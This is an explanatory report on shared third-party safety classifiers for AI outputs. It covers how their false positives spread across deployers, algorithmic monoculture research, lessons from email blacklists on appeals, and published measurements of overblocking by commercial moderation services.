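# Shared third-party safety classifiers for AI outputs: how errors spread, who pays for false positives, and what email blacklists teach about appeals

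## Background: shared safety classifiers, email blacklists and due process

A safety classifier is a model that estimates whether a piece of text or an image is harmful. Deployers (companies or people who offer products built on AI models) use classifiers to check what users type and what the AI model writes back. Many deployers do not build their own classifier, and instead send the text to someone else's or download one. A shared classifier is a single model that an outside party, the operator, runs or supplies and that many deployers use to decide what their users may see.

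Sharing a classifier is cheap and often sensible. But if the operator's model mistakes a paragraph about overdoses in a nursing textbook for encouragement of self-harm, that paragraph can disappear from a study app and a hospital chatbot on the same day. The people who wanted to read it usually have no dealings with the operator and may not know the operator exists. Nobody outside the industry can say with much precision how common sharing is. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study of how online platforms moderate posts with large language models, Wisniak (2025) found that companies without their own model typically adapt a third party's, and that some startups adapt models for moderation and sell them on, but that there is hardly any public information on who uses which model.

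Email administrators have used the same arrangement since 1997. An email blacklist is a published list of internet addresses or domains that mail servers consult before they accept a message. When one operator lists a sender, thousands of subscribers (parties that act on an operator's judgements) can refuse that sender's mail. Blacklist operators have therefore received complaints from wrongly listed senders for almost thirty years, and have had to develop procedures for delisting, the removal of an entry.

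### One output, step by step

Suppose a nursing student asks a study app how much paracetamol it takes to damage the liver, and the AI model behind the app writes an accurate answer. Before showing it, the app sends the answer to an outside classifier, such as OpenAI's free moderation service. That service returns a yes-or-no flag and, for each of thirteen categories, a score between 0 and 1. The categories include harassment, violence, illicit advice and self-harm instructions, and a higher score means higher confidence that the content belongs in the category.

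The deployer still has to pick a threshold, the score above which it blocks text. Suppose the answer scores 0.62 for self-harm instructions and the app's threshold is 0.5. The app withholds the answer and shows an apology. It could instead pass the answer to a human reviewer, or show it and log the flag against the student's account. OpenAI lists all three kinds of response (filtering, review and intervention with accounts). A logged flag may matter more to the student than a withheld answer, if she could lose her account after a few more flags.

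OpenAI advises deployers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. It also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag merely because it discusses something harmful. Ready-made software makes automatic blocking easy, though. Mozilla.ai documents a wrapper, *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, that marks a text as invalid if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds a threshold, by default 0.5. A deployer can therefore lower the threshold to block more, but raising it does not release a text that OpenAI has flagged.

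Many chat products display text as the model produces it, but OpenAI's scores arrive only when the whole output is ready. These products must either hold the text back until the scores arrive or withdraw it after the user has started reading.

### Three forms of supply, and who can change the classifier

OpenAI hosts the classifier behind its moderation service, and only OpenAI can alter it. The company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and tells deployers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. A correction or a new mistake can therefore reach every deployer at once. A deployer can avoid unexpected changes by pinning a dated version, as the Mozilla.ai wrapper allows, but it then misses later fixes. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Moderation* that outsiders can send queries to commercial moderation services and read the answers,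 but cannot inspect the model.

A downloadable guard model (a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe) gives the deployer control over it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models under a licence that lets anyone modify them. A traditional classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without the written policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. With the gpt-oss-safeguard models, the deployer supplies the policy along with the text to be labelled. The nursing app could add a sentence permitting clinical facts about overdoses and test the result the same afternoon. However, these models need more computing power, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

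A downloadable classifier gives the deployer more control and the supplier less. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the host of a proprietary model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas a fix to a downloadable model works only if downstream developers choose to install it. Old copies of a classifier may therefore repeat a false positive (harmless content judged harmful) for years after the supplier has fixed it.

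The third form is a filter that comes with the AI model a deployer buys through a provider's programming interface, or API. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a system with four harm categories and four severity levels, which by default blocks anything of medium severity or above. Customers can raise or lower that threshold, but they need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off or have it annotate without blocking. Google's Gemini models have adjustable filters, which are off by default according to *Safety settings*. They also have a second layer against severe harms, which is always on and which deployers cannot modify. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples of these harms.

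In both bundled systems, the provider controls the model and the deployer controls at most the threshold. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says the company does not use customers' prompts or completions to retrain the filter without their consent. This is good for privacy, but it also means that wrong blocks are not used to improve the filter by default. The same page says that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the deployer has to check for an error message to find out.

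### How a mail server consults a blacklist

*DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) traces the practice to 1997, when two engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam. They soon distributed it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses, which is why such lists are often called DNSBLs.

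The lookup uses the directory for a purpose it was not designed for. Suppose a server at the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver mail. The receiving server reverses the four numbers to get 99.2.0.192, adds the blacklist's domain name at the end, and looks up the result in the directory as if it were an ordinary website's name. If no record exists, the address is not on the list. If a record exists, it conventionally contains 127.0.0.2, a dummy value that means "listed". A second record should give the reason in words, often with a link to more detail, and the receiving server often copies those words into the error message that goes back to the sender.

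Mail servers keep recent answers in a cache, and each list sets how long an answer stays valid. Levine suggests several days for a list of home-connection addresses, which change slowly, and minutes for addresses just seen sending spam. A delisting therefore takes full effect only after the old answers expire.

The subscriber also chooses what the receiving server does with a listing. Spamhaus, a large blacklist operator, says the server can either reject the message immediately or accept it and tag it for further filtering. If the server rejects the message, a single mistaken entry is enough to block it. According to Levine, servers are commonly set up to check several lists in turn and reject at the first match, so an error on any of the lists can block the message.

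The free filter SpamAssassin instead runs many tests on each message, adds up the points and marks the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold. In Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, a listing by the blacklist SpamCop is worth between 1.2 and 1.4 points and a listing on Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist between 3.3 and 3.6, depending on which other tests are running. The default threshold is 5.0. The two listings together fall just short of it, so the filter marks the message only if it also looks suspicious in some other way. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* calls 5.0 "quite aggressive" and suggests 8 or 10 for an internet provider. An administrator who no longer trusts a list can set its score to zero.

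Levine warns that anyone who uses these lists is entrusting part of the job of managing a server to the people who run the lists. The administrator is still responsible for what the server blocks, as Lewis and Sergeant (2012) insist in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*.

### Why most blocks can be wrong when the error rate is low

Three quantities describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks; Hartmann and colleagues call a high rate "over-moderation". Precision is the share of blocks that are correct. Recall alone is of very little use for judging a filter because a list that matched every message would catch all the spam, as Apache SpamAssassin's *DNS Blocklists* notes.

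An invented example shows how the three interact. A deployer's model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it blocks 900 of the harmful outputs and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of the 10,890 blocked outputs, 900 are harmful, which is a precision of about 8%. The operator can truthfully advertise that 99% of harmless outputs get through, even though about eleven out of every twelve blocked outputs are harmless.

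In general, if p is the share of outputs that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate,

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When harmful content is this rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The table shows the formula's results for a million outputs, with recall fixed at 90%.

| Share harmful | False positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
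|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

A false positive rate of 1% is roughly realistic. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) uses it as the strict setting for a production guard. It also reports that one guard model that reasons before answering kept only about a tenth of its recall at that setting, so 90% recall may be generous. Spam filters aim for a lower false positive rate. The SpamAssassin developers, for example, tuned their scores for roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages, or 0.04%. For the harmful share, Cyber Daily quotes an OpenAI estimate that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. Much of that content would not be harmful to answer, but the estimate gives a sense of how rare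 the content a single category targets can be.

Precision on real traffic varies widely between safety classifiers. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites a comparison on real user traffic in which the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B had 11.4% precision and a rival, Bielik Guard, had 77.7%. A few percent of that traffic was harmful. A broad detector that flags many inputs scores well on test sets where at least 44% of the items are harmful, and model rankings on those sets do not carry over to real traffic. Some of the broad models' apparent errors may be correct under their own rules, which cover subjects that the Polish scheme leaves out.

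A deployer could not do this calculation for OpenAI's hosted classifier, because OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives no false positive rate at any threshold. It reports precision averaged over all levels of recall for each category, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content on tests from September 2024.

Low precision can be acceptable. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does the same calculation for defences against deceptive interactions, argues that the acceptable level depends on how much of a burden the intervention imposes, so a callback before a large bank transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls can. For a safety classifier, much of that burden depends on whether a wrongly blocked person can get the decision reversed.

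### Due process as a standard

Lawyers use "due process" for the procedures that a government owes people before, or soon after, it takes something from them. Applied to a wrong block, the idea comes down to six elements:

- notice: the affected person learns that a block has happened and whose judgement caused it;
- reasons, specific enough that the person can answer them;
- a chance to contest the decision and to submit evidence;
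- a reviewer who is able to change the result;
- a time limit for the answer;
- repair of the harm, such as restoring the text or account and fixing whatever would cause the same block tomorrow.

Constitutional due process restrains governments and mostly does not bind private operators. Some statutes impose parts of it on companies. Wisniak mentions the duty under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act to notify users of moderation decisions. But in general, the term refers to a standard for judging procedures, not a right that a blocked user could enforce in court.

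By this measure, an email rejection based on a blacklist has an advantage over a blocked AI output, because the sender often receives the reason with the error message. When a bundled AI filter blocks an output, the information goes to the deployer's software. Microsoft's API returns a code in place of the text, while Google's clears the text and names the category. The deployer decides what the user sees. Google suggests a friendly message, which need not mention a classifier, saying that the request could not be fulfilled under the deployer's content guidelines.

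It is harder to find a reviewer who can change the result. A deployer can often release a text in its own product, but only a correction at the source, meaning a change to the shared classifier or list itself, helps the next person who meets the same error elsewhere. Müller (2025) reported on Microsoft's public question forum that the company's filter kept blocking transcripts of psychology and psychiatry sessions, which licensed clinicians had made with their patients' consent. He knew about the block and had found somewhere to complain. Support staff said they had forwarded his request for an exception, but he saw no change.

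## Theory: what sharing a classifier does to the pattern of errors

When one product's filter wrongly blocks a clinician's transcripts, the clinician can try another product. This works if the other product's filter makes different mistakes, but if both products use the same classifier, the second will block the transcripts too.

Computer scientists and philosophers have studied this problem mostly in hiring, where many employers screen applicants with software from the same few vendors. They call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region that grows only one crop. Researchers disagree about how much harm monoculture does, and some arguments on both sides depend on features of hiring that content filters lack.

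### Measuring failure by everyone

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines a systemic failure as a case in which every decision-maker a person deals with fails that person. For content filters, this means every deployer blocks the same harmless text. The paper's broader term, outcome homogenization, is the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker.

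A raw count of systemic failures is hard to interpret, because inaccurate systems produce many of them by coincidence. Two unrelated filters that each block half of all harmless texts will both block about a quarter of them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore divide the observed rate by the rate that coincidence would produce:

H = (share of cases in which all k decision-makers fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

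Each f is the failure rate of one decision-maker. H is 1 when joint failures are as common as they would be if the decision-makers failed independently, and higher when failures fall on the same people more often than that. Suppose two deployers each have a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors were independent, both would block 1 harmless text in 10,000. If both block 50 in 10,000, H is 50. If they share a classifier and a threshold, they block the same 100 in 10,000, and H is 100, the maximum for these rates.

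That maximum grows very fast with the number of deployers. For ten deployers with a 1% false positive rate, it is 10¹⁸. So H is useful for detecting whether errors coincide, but it's a poor measure of how many people they harm, and studies need to report the raw rate of systemic failure as well.

### Ten deployers with the same error rate

Suppose ten deployers each check the same million harmless texts and wrongly block 1% of them. In one case, they use ten classifiers whose errors are independent. In the other, they all use one classifier with one threshold.

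| Deployers that block a text | Texts, ten independent classifiers | Texts, one shared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 904,382 | 990,000 |
| One | 91,352 | 0 |
| Two | 4,152 | 0 |
| Three to nine | 114 | 0 |
| All ten | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total wrong blocks | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Independent filters and a shared classifier produce the same number of wrong blocks but distribute them differently. With independent errors, a harmless text gets past all ten filters with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so at least one deployer blocks about 9.6% of harmless texts. The probability that all ten block a given text is 0.01¹⁰, which is effectively zero. With the shared classifier, all ten deployers block the same 1% of harmless texts and none blocks the rest.

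Neither column is clearly better. With independent classifiers, almost ten times as many texts are blocked by at least one deployer, but nearly all of those texts remain available from nine of the ten. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that going from no acceptances to one usually matters much more to a person than going from one to two. They call switching to another provider a form of informal redress, which people have only if some provider gets their case right. With a shared classifier, the 10,000 texts stay blocked until someone corrects the error at the source, although that correction can then fix all ten products at once.

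For harmful texts, the same arithmetic favours sharing. Suppose each classifier catches 90% of them. If the errors are independent, all ten deployers will catch a given harmful text only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a persistent person could get about 65% of harmful texts from at least one product. With a shared classifier, that person could get only 10%. Sharing therefore makes it less useful to try several products in search of a bomb recipe, but a trick that defeats the shared classifier will work at all ten.

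The example is idealised in two ways. First, ten AI models asked the same question will phrase their answers differently, and the classifier may score some versions higher than others. The shared column fits best where the text is fixed, as with an uploaded transcript or a quoted page. Second, separate classifiers are unlikely to be fully independent, since Toups and colleagues found that different suppliers' models fail on the same items more often than they would by chance. Even one alternative can still help a lot. If nine deployers share a classifier and the tenth uses an independent one with the same error rate, the number of texts that all ten block falls from 10,000 to 100.

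### Different thresholds on one score

Deployers who share a classifier often choose their own thresholds, which looks like a source of variety. It is a limited one. Write s(x) for the score that the classifier gives to text x, and B(t) for the set of texts that a deployer with threshold t blocks:

B(t) = {x : s(x) > t}

A text that scores above one deployer's threshold also scores above any lower threshold. Each deployer therefore blocks everything that more lenient deployers block, and all of them block whatever the most lenient one blocks.

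Suppose three deployers share a classifier but use thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and wrongly block 3%, 1% and 0.2% of harmless texts. Only the most lenient deployer would let through the nursing student's answer about paracetamol, which scored 0.62. Any harmless text that the most lenient deployer blocks is also blocked by the other two, so 0.2% of harmless texts are blocked by all three. If the deployers had independent classifiers with the same error rates, all three would block only 0.00006% of harmless texts (0.03 × 0.01 × 0.002), or 6 in ten million.

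Varied thresholds can therefore let harmless texts with middling scores through at some deployers, but a harmless text that scores 0.97 is still blocked by all of them. An operator who wanted to reduce systemic failure would look for these high-scoring errors first.

When a classifier scores several categories, one deployer may be strict about violence and lenient about self-harm, and another the reverse, so neither blocks everything that the other blocks. The nesting still holds within each category, so every deployer will block a text whose self-harm score exceeds the highest self-harm threshold that any of them uses. Software can also impose a common minimum of blocking. The Mozilla.ai wrapper always blocks what OpenAI flags, so all deployers who use it with the same version of the classifier share the errors in those flags.

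### Sharing only parts of a classifier

Many deployers share only some components of a classifier. They may fine-tune the same downloadable guard model on their own examples, or train separate models on the same public dataset. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing such components also makes outcomes more homogeneous.

The training-data experiments compared models that all learned from the same sample of people with models that each learned from their own sample, equally large and from the same source. The tasks included predicting who would get a good loan, using 1,000 German credit contracts, and who was employed or had health insurance, using a US census survey. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing a sample generally made failures more homogeneous, with some exceptions. In the credit experiment, error rates were nearly identical under the two arrangements, so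 measuring accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

In the census data, homogenization was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, for which H stayed close to 1. An audit that only compares groups can therefore miss people whom every model fails.

The results for shared foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to specific tasks, were mixed. In one set of experiments, models predicted from photographs of celebrities whether the person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Bommasani and colleagues expected the models trained from scratch to be the least homogeneous, since these shared no foundation model, but they were the most homogeneous. The researchers guess that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while the adapted models had also learned from a much larger collection of images.

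For both images and text, training only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged foundation model gave more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters. But a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged gave about the same result as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared parameters explains little. None of these models was a safety classifier, and the tasks were small. The experiments mainly suggest that two deployers who fine-tune the same guard model would have to test both versions on the same texts to learn how much their errors overlap.

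Such a test needs a baseline, and researchers disagree about which one to use. The formula for H treats any shared errors beyond those expected by chance as homogenization. But some items are hard for every classifier, and two unrelated ones may both misjudge a sarcastic threat. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Once it accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

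However, the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, a question that all of them got wrong counted as hard, so the models' errors seemed uncorrelated. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. Toups and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They kept the simple baseline, arguing that what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person.

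The remedy depends on why the deployers' classifiers fail together, though the reason makes no difference to a blocked reader. If they fail together because they share data or a model, buying from a different supplier should help. If the text is hard for any available classifier, switching won't help, and the deployer probably needs a human reviewer.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes the group worse off

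So far the example has held accuracy constant. In practice, deployers share a classifier partly because it's better than anything they could build themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing a better algorithm need not improve decisions overall.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Under two conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though the two people hired would be better on average if both firms used their human evaluators.

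The reason is that when both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires last gets the second name on the same list. An independent evaluator would have ranked the candidates separately. One of the theorem's conditions ensures that this separate ranking is useful. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list must be better, on average, than the second name on that list. The other condition is that a firm does better when its rival is less accurate, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind.

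The effect of sharing can be small. In one example with three candidates, the loss was about 4%. In a simulation with three firms, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem mostly doesn't apply to content filters, because deployers don't compete for the same items. If the study app shows an answer about paracetamol, the hospital chatbot can show it too. Each deployer's errors depend only on its own classifier, so the total is their sum. Suppose the ten deployers replace their independent classifiers with a shared one that has a false positive rate of 0.8%. Wrong blocks fall from 100,000 to 80,000 per million harmless texts, and no runner-up effect cancels the gain. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that sharing a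 better classifier will produce more mistakes in total. The remaining objection is exclusion, because the number of harmless texts that no deployer will show rises from practically none to 8,000 per million.

### The defence of monoculture, and whether it covers filters

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that the exclusion objection fails, at least in hiring. (Raghavan also co-authored the theorem above.) The objection is that if all firms use the same algorithm, they will all reject the same candidates. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms can't all hire the same person, so once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next firm hires the runner-up. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job however many algorithms the firms use, though monoculture can change which ten.

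This reply assumes a fixed number of jobs, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. They grant that if every firm hired every candidate who scored above a fixed threshold, a candidate would be more likely to find work when firms used different algorithms. They dismiss this case because it would mean that using different algorithms creates jobs, which they see no reason to expect.

A safety filter works this way, with a fixed threshold and no limit on how many texts may pass. Using several classifiers would let more harmless texts reach readers in at least one product, because showing a text in one product doesn't take a place away from another text. It would also let more harmful texts through. Human reviewers' limited time does cap how many texts a deployer can review, but one company's review of a text doesn't remove it from another company's queue. In this respect, moderation is much closer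 to the case that Hedden and Raghavan set aside than to the one they defend.

The difference also affects Hedden and Raghavan's argument about social groups. They point out that a candidate can end up jobless under ninety algorithms without coming last on any of them. Even someone whom every algorithm ranks second may get nothing if each firm hires a different favourite. This is their answer to the worry that a single algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than ninety are. With thresholds, however, a text is unavailable everywhere only if every deployer's classifier scores it too high, so the worry is justified for filters. If one shared classifier is biased against a dialect, its speakers have nowhere else to go, whereas separate classifiers would all have to share the bias to shut them out.

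*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. In 42 cases, more than one company used the same model. The paper counts a score below 0.5 as a rejection, as pymetrics did in its own publications, although clients used the scores in various ways. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, a higher rate than independent decisions would produce.

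The researchers then calculated how every applicant would have scored for every position, and found that each would have passed for at least one. But to bring the share of people rejected every time below 0.1%, applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications each, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In an older dataset of 83,000 applications to large American firms, however, assuming that decisions were independent predicted the rate of total rejection very accurately.

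Hedden and Raghavan respond to this kind of evidence by arguing that the vendor's scores only decide who gets a closer look, which is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. If the number of jobs is fixed, letting more people through the first stage just means that more of them fail later. That seems a fair reply in hiring, but it doesn't apply to text filtering, because a text that passes the filter reaches the reader.

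The case closest to moderation in Hedden and Raghavan's paper is film awards. Every festival can give its prize to the same actor, and they accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people there. They expect competition to soften the effect, since audiences would lose interest in identical awards. Competition might also push deployers to correct errors. A company that sells to hospitals has good reason to notice that its filter blocks clinical text, and could win customers by fixing it. For general products the pressure is probably weaker, because wrong blocks are rare and the user may never learn that a classifier was responsible.

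### What sharing makes easier

Hedden and Raghavan also make a positive case for using one system, and this part of their argument carries over better to safety classifiers. They argue that bias is easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm than when they depend on how many algorithms interact. If an outside researcher finds that a shared classifier over-blocks a dialect, the finding applies to every deployer, and the operator can fix the problem once for all of them.

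However, this advantage depends on knowing which products use the classifier, and outsiders rarely know that. Bommasani and colleagues point out that measuring systemic failure for individuals requires linking one person's outcomes across several companies, which privacy rules may prevent. Measuring it for texts is easier, since anyone with access can send the same text to several services.

The other argument for sharing is that the shared system can be an ensemble, which combines several algorithms, for example by averaging their scores. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose quality they could only estimate. Firms that all used the average of many estimates hired the best people. Firms that each used their own estimate came a close second, and firms that all used the same single estimate did worst.

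Suppose three classifiers have independent errors, and each has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 90%. Three deployers can each use a different one, or all three can use an ensemble that blocks a text when at least two of the classifiers would. The table compares the results for a million harmless texts.

| Arrangement | Total wrong blocks | Harmless texts that all three block | Recall of each deployer |
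|---|---|---|---|
| One shared classifier | 30,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| Three separate classifiers | 30,000 | 1 | 90% |
| One shared ensemble | 894 | 298 | 97.2% |

The ensemble makes far fewer mistakes than either alternative and catches more harmful text, but it still leaves 298 harmless texts blocked everywhere, compared with one under separate classifiers. Most people would surely accept that trade. SpamAssassin's points system already applies a version of the ensemble idea to email.

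The gain may not be available in practice. Running three classifiers costs more than running one, and Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that ensembles are always feasible, because someone has to collect and maintain all the information the separate algorithms use. The calculation also assumes that the classifiers make errors independently. If all three mistake clinical language for encouragement of self-harm, taking a vote won't correct the error.

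Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show that an operator who trains several models on a single dataset may or may not get independent errors, depending on where the errors come from. If a model gets a text wrong because of randomness in training, retraining on the same data can produce a model that gets it right. If the data contain nothing that would teach any model the right answer, retraining won't help, and the operator needs more data.

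When a rare group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a random sample of n examples contains nobody from the group is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one harmless text in 10,000 is a therapy transcript, a training set of 10,000 random texts has a 37% chance of containing none. With 50,000 texts, the chance falls to 0.7%. If the transcripts are missing, every model trained on the set may fail on them, even if its overall accuracy is excellent.

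### Learning from blocked texts

If everyone avoids an option because a shared algorithm rates it poorly, nobody finds out if the rating was wrong. Critics have barely developed this objection to sharing an algorithm, but Hedden and Raghavan find it the most compelling. They simulated people who choose in turn between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. When the better option had bad luck early on, people could stop choosing it for good. Splitting the people into groups that couldn't see each other's results made the final combined record identify the better option more often.

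This worry seems at least as serious for filters as for hiring. A firm that can't get its favourite candidate has to try someone else, and may find that person better than expected. A deployer never has to show a text that its classifier has flagged. If all deployers withhold the same text, they get no evidence that readers would have used it harmlessly. Hedden and Raghavan note that large platforms deal with the problem by deliberately showing some results that they rate lower. A safety operator can't reasonably release suspected bomb recipes to test its classifier, but it could have people read a random sample of blocked texts if its customers consent.

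### Pluralism of outcomes

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to decide when a shared algorithm is a problem. It borrows the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it is both pervasive, affecting many people and opportunities, and strict, acting as an absolute bar rather than a mild preference. Algorithmic pluralism exists when no algorithm is pervasive or strict enough to form a severe bottleneck.

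They distinguish variety in algorithm components, criteria, decision processes, decision-makers and the opportunities people end up with. Only variety in opportunities is necessary, and the other kinds are useful as far as they help to produce it. Ten companies that use one algorithm and reach identical decisions don't count as plural, but a single algorithm can, for instance if it includes some randomness so that the same people don't always lose.

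Randomness is a poor fit for safety filters because people can try again. If a filter let through a random tenth of the texts it would otherwise block, someone who submitted the same request twenty times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. Reducing strictness is more promising. Each deployer can, on its own, send texts with borderline scores to a reviewer instead of blocking them. Pervasiveness is harder to change because it depends on which classifier everyone else has bought. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a single organisation can't always fix homogenization and may have no incentive to try.

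## Tests of moderation services and guard models

Whether a shared classifier becomes a severe bottleneck depends on which harmless texts it blocks and whether rival classifiers block them too. Researchers have often measured the first by sending a classifier texts that someone has already judged harmless and counting how many it flags. There is much less evidence on whether rival classifiers block the same texts.

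### Five commercial services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues tested how well five commercial services recognise hate speech: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation service, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They sent about five million queries from four public datasets of English text, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. Civil Comments contains reader comments that average 48 words, and HateXplain contains short posts. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implied hate, which avoids slurs. A language model wrote part of ToxiGen.

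The table gives each service's false positive rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 32.0% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 21.8% | 1.2% |

On Civil Comments, false positive rates range from 3.3% for Perspective to 58.4% for Google's service, so a news site that used Google's service would have blocked about 18 times as many of these harmless comments as one that used Perspective. But Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so the dataset may make Perspective look better than it is. Jigsaw's documentation reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so 0.5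 is no better than guessing. Hartmann and colleagues found an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

A low false positive rate can also mean that a service flags very little. Perspective wrongly flagged just 1.2% of the harmless items in ToxiGen, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Its AUC of 0.83 shows that its scores separated the two kinds of text fairly well, so a deployer could have caught more hate by lowering the threshold. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 0.52, which is barely better than guessing. No threshold would have worked well with those scores, so only Google could have fixed the problem.

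### Which harmless speech the services flagged

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether merely mentioning a group raises a score by replacing words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. They used 34 word pairs in 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores at all five services. The word "gay" added 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ label. With a threshold of 0.5, an extra 0.24 is enough to block a harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.3.

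The effect was small for some groups, and words for Latino people often got lower scores than "white" did. Amazon's service had the strongest bias overall, against words for Muslims and Jews, while OpenAI's seemed the least biased.

Training data are a likely cause. In HateXplain, 85% of the posts that contain these neutral group names are labeled "hateful". A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating the name itself as a sign of hate.

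Token attribution supported the same conclusion. This method hides different combinations of words in a text, measures how the score changes, and divides the score among the words accordingly. It took more than a million queries, so the researchers applied it only to the services' mistakes on two datasets. Of the 50 words or word groups that contributed most to Google's false positives on ToxiGen, 26 were names for groups of people.

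Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by type. Neutral sentences that mention a group made up 27% of Microsoft's sample and 6% of Perspective's. Descriptive statements made up 35% of Google's. Counter-speech, in which someone objects to hate and often has to repeat it, made up 6% to 9% of every service's sample. Slurs that members of a group had reclaimed made up 10% of OpenAI's sample but none of Google's or Perspective's.

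The two readers also thought that the service was right and the dataset's label wrong in 2% to 13% of the sampled cases, and they couldn't decide about another 9% to 17%. The true false positive rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than those in the table, but not by enough to change the conclusions about Google or Microsoft.

The researchers ran all these queries between March and August 2024. They ran the first two experiments twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results. But operators can retrain a hosted classifier without announcing it, as happened with Perspective, so the rates may be quite different now.

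Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guards in *POLY-GUARD*, including newer services from three of the same companies: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails. They collected more than 150 safety policies, from social media rules to financial regulation, and had language models write texts that each broke a particular rule. They then had each text rewritten to comply with the rule while keeping the same subject, in order to test whether the guards would wrongly flag harmless text.

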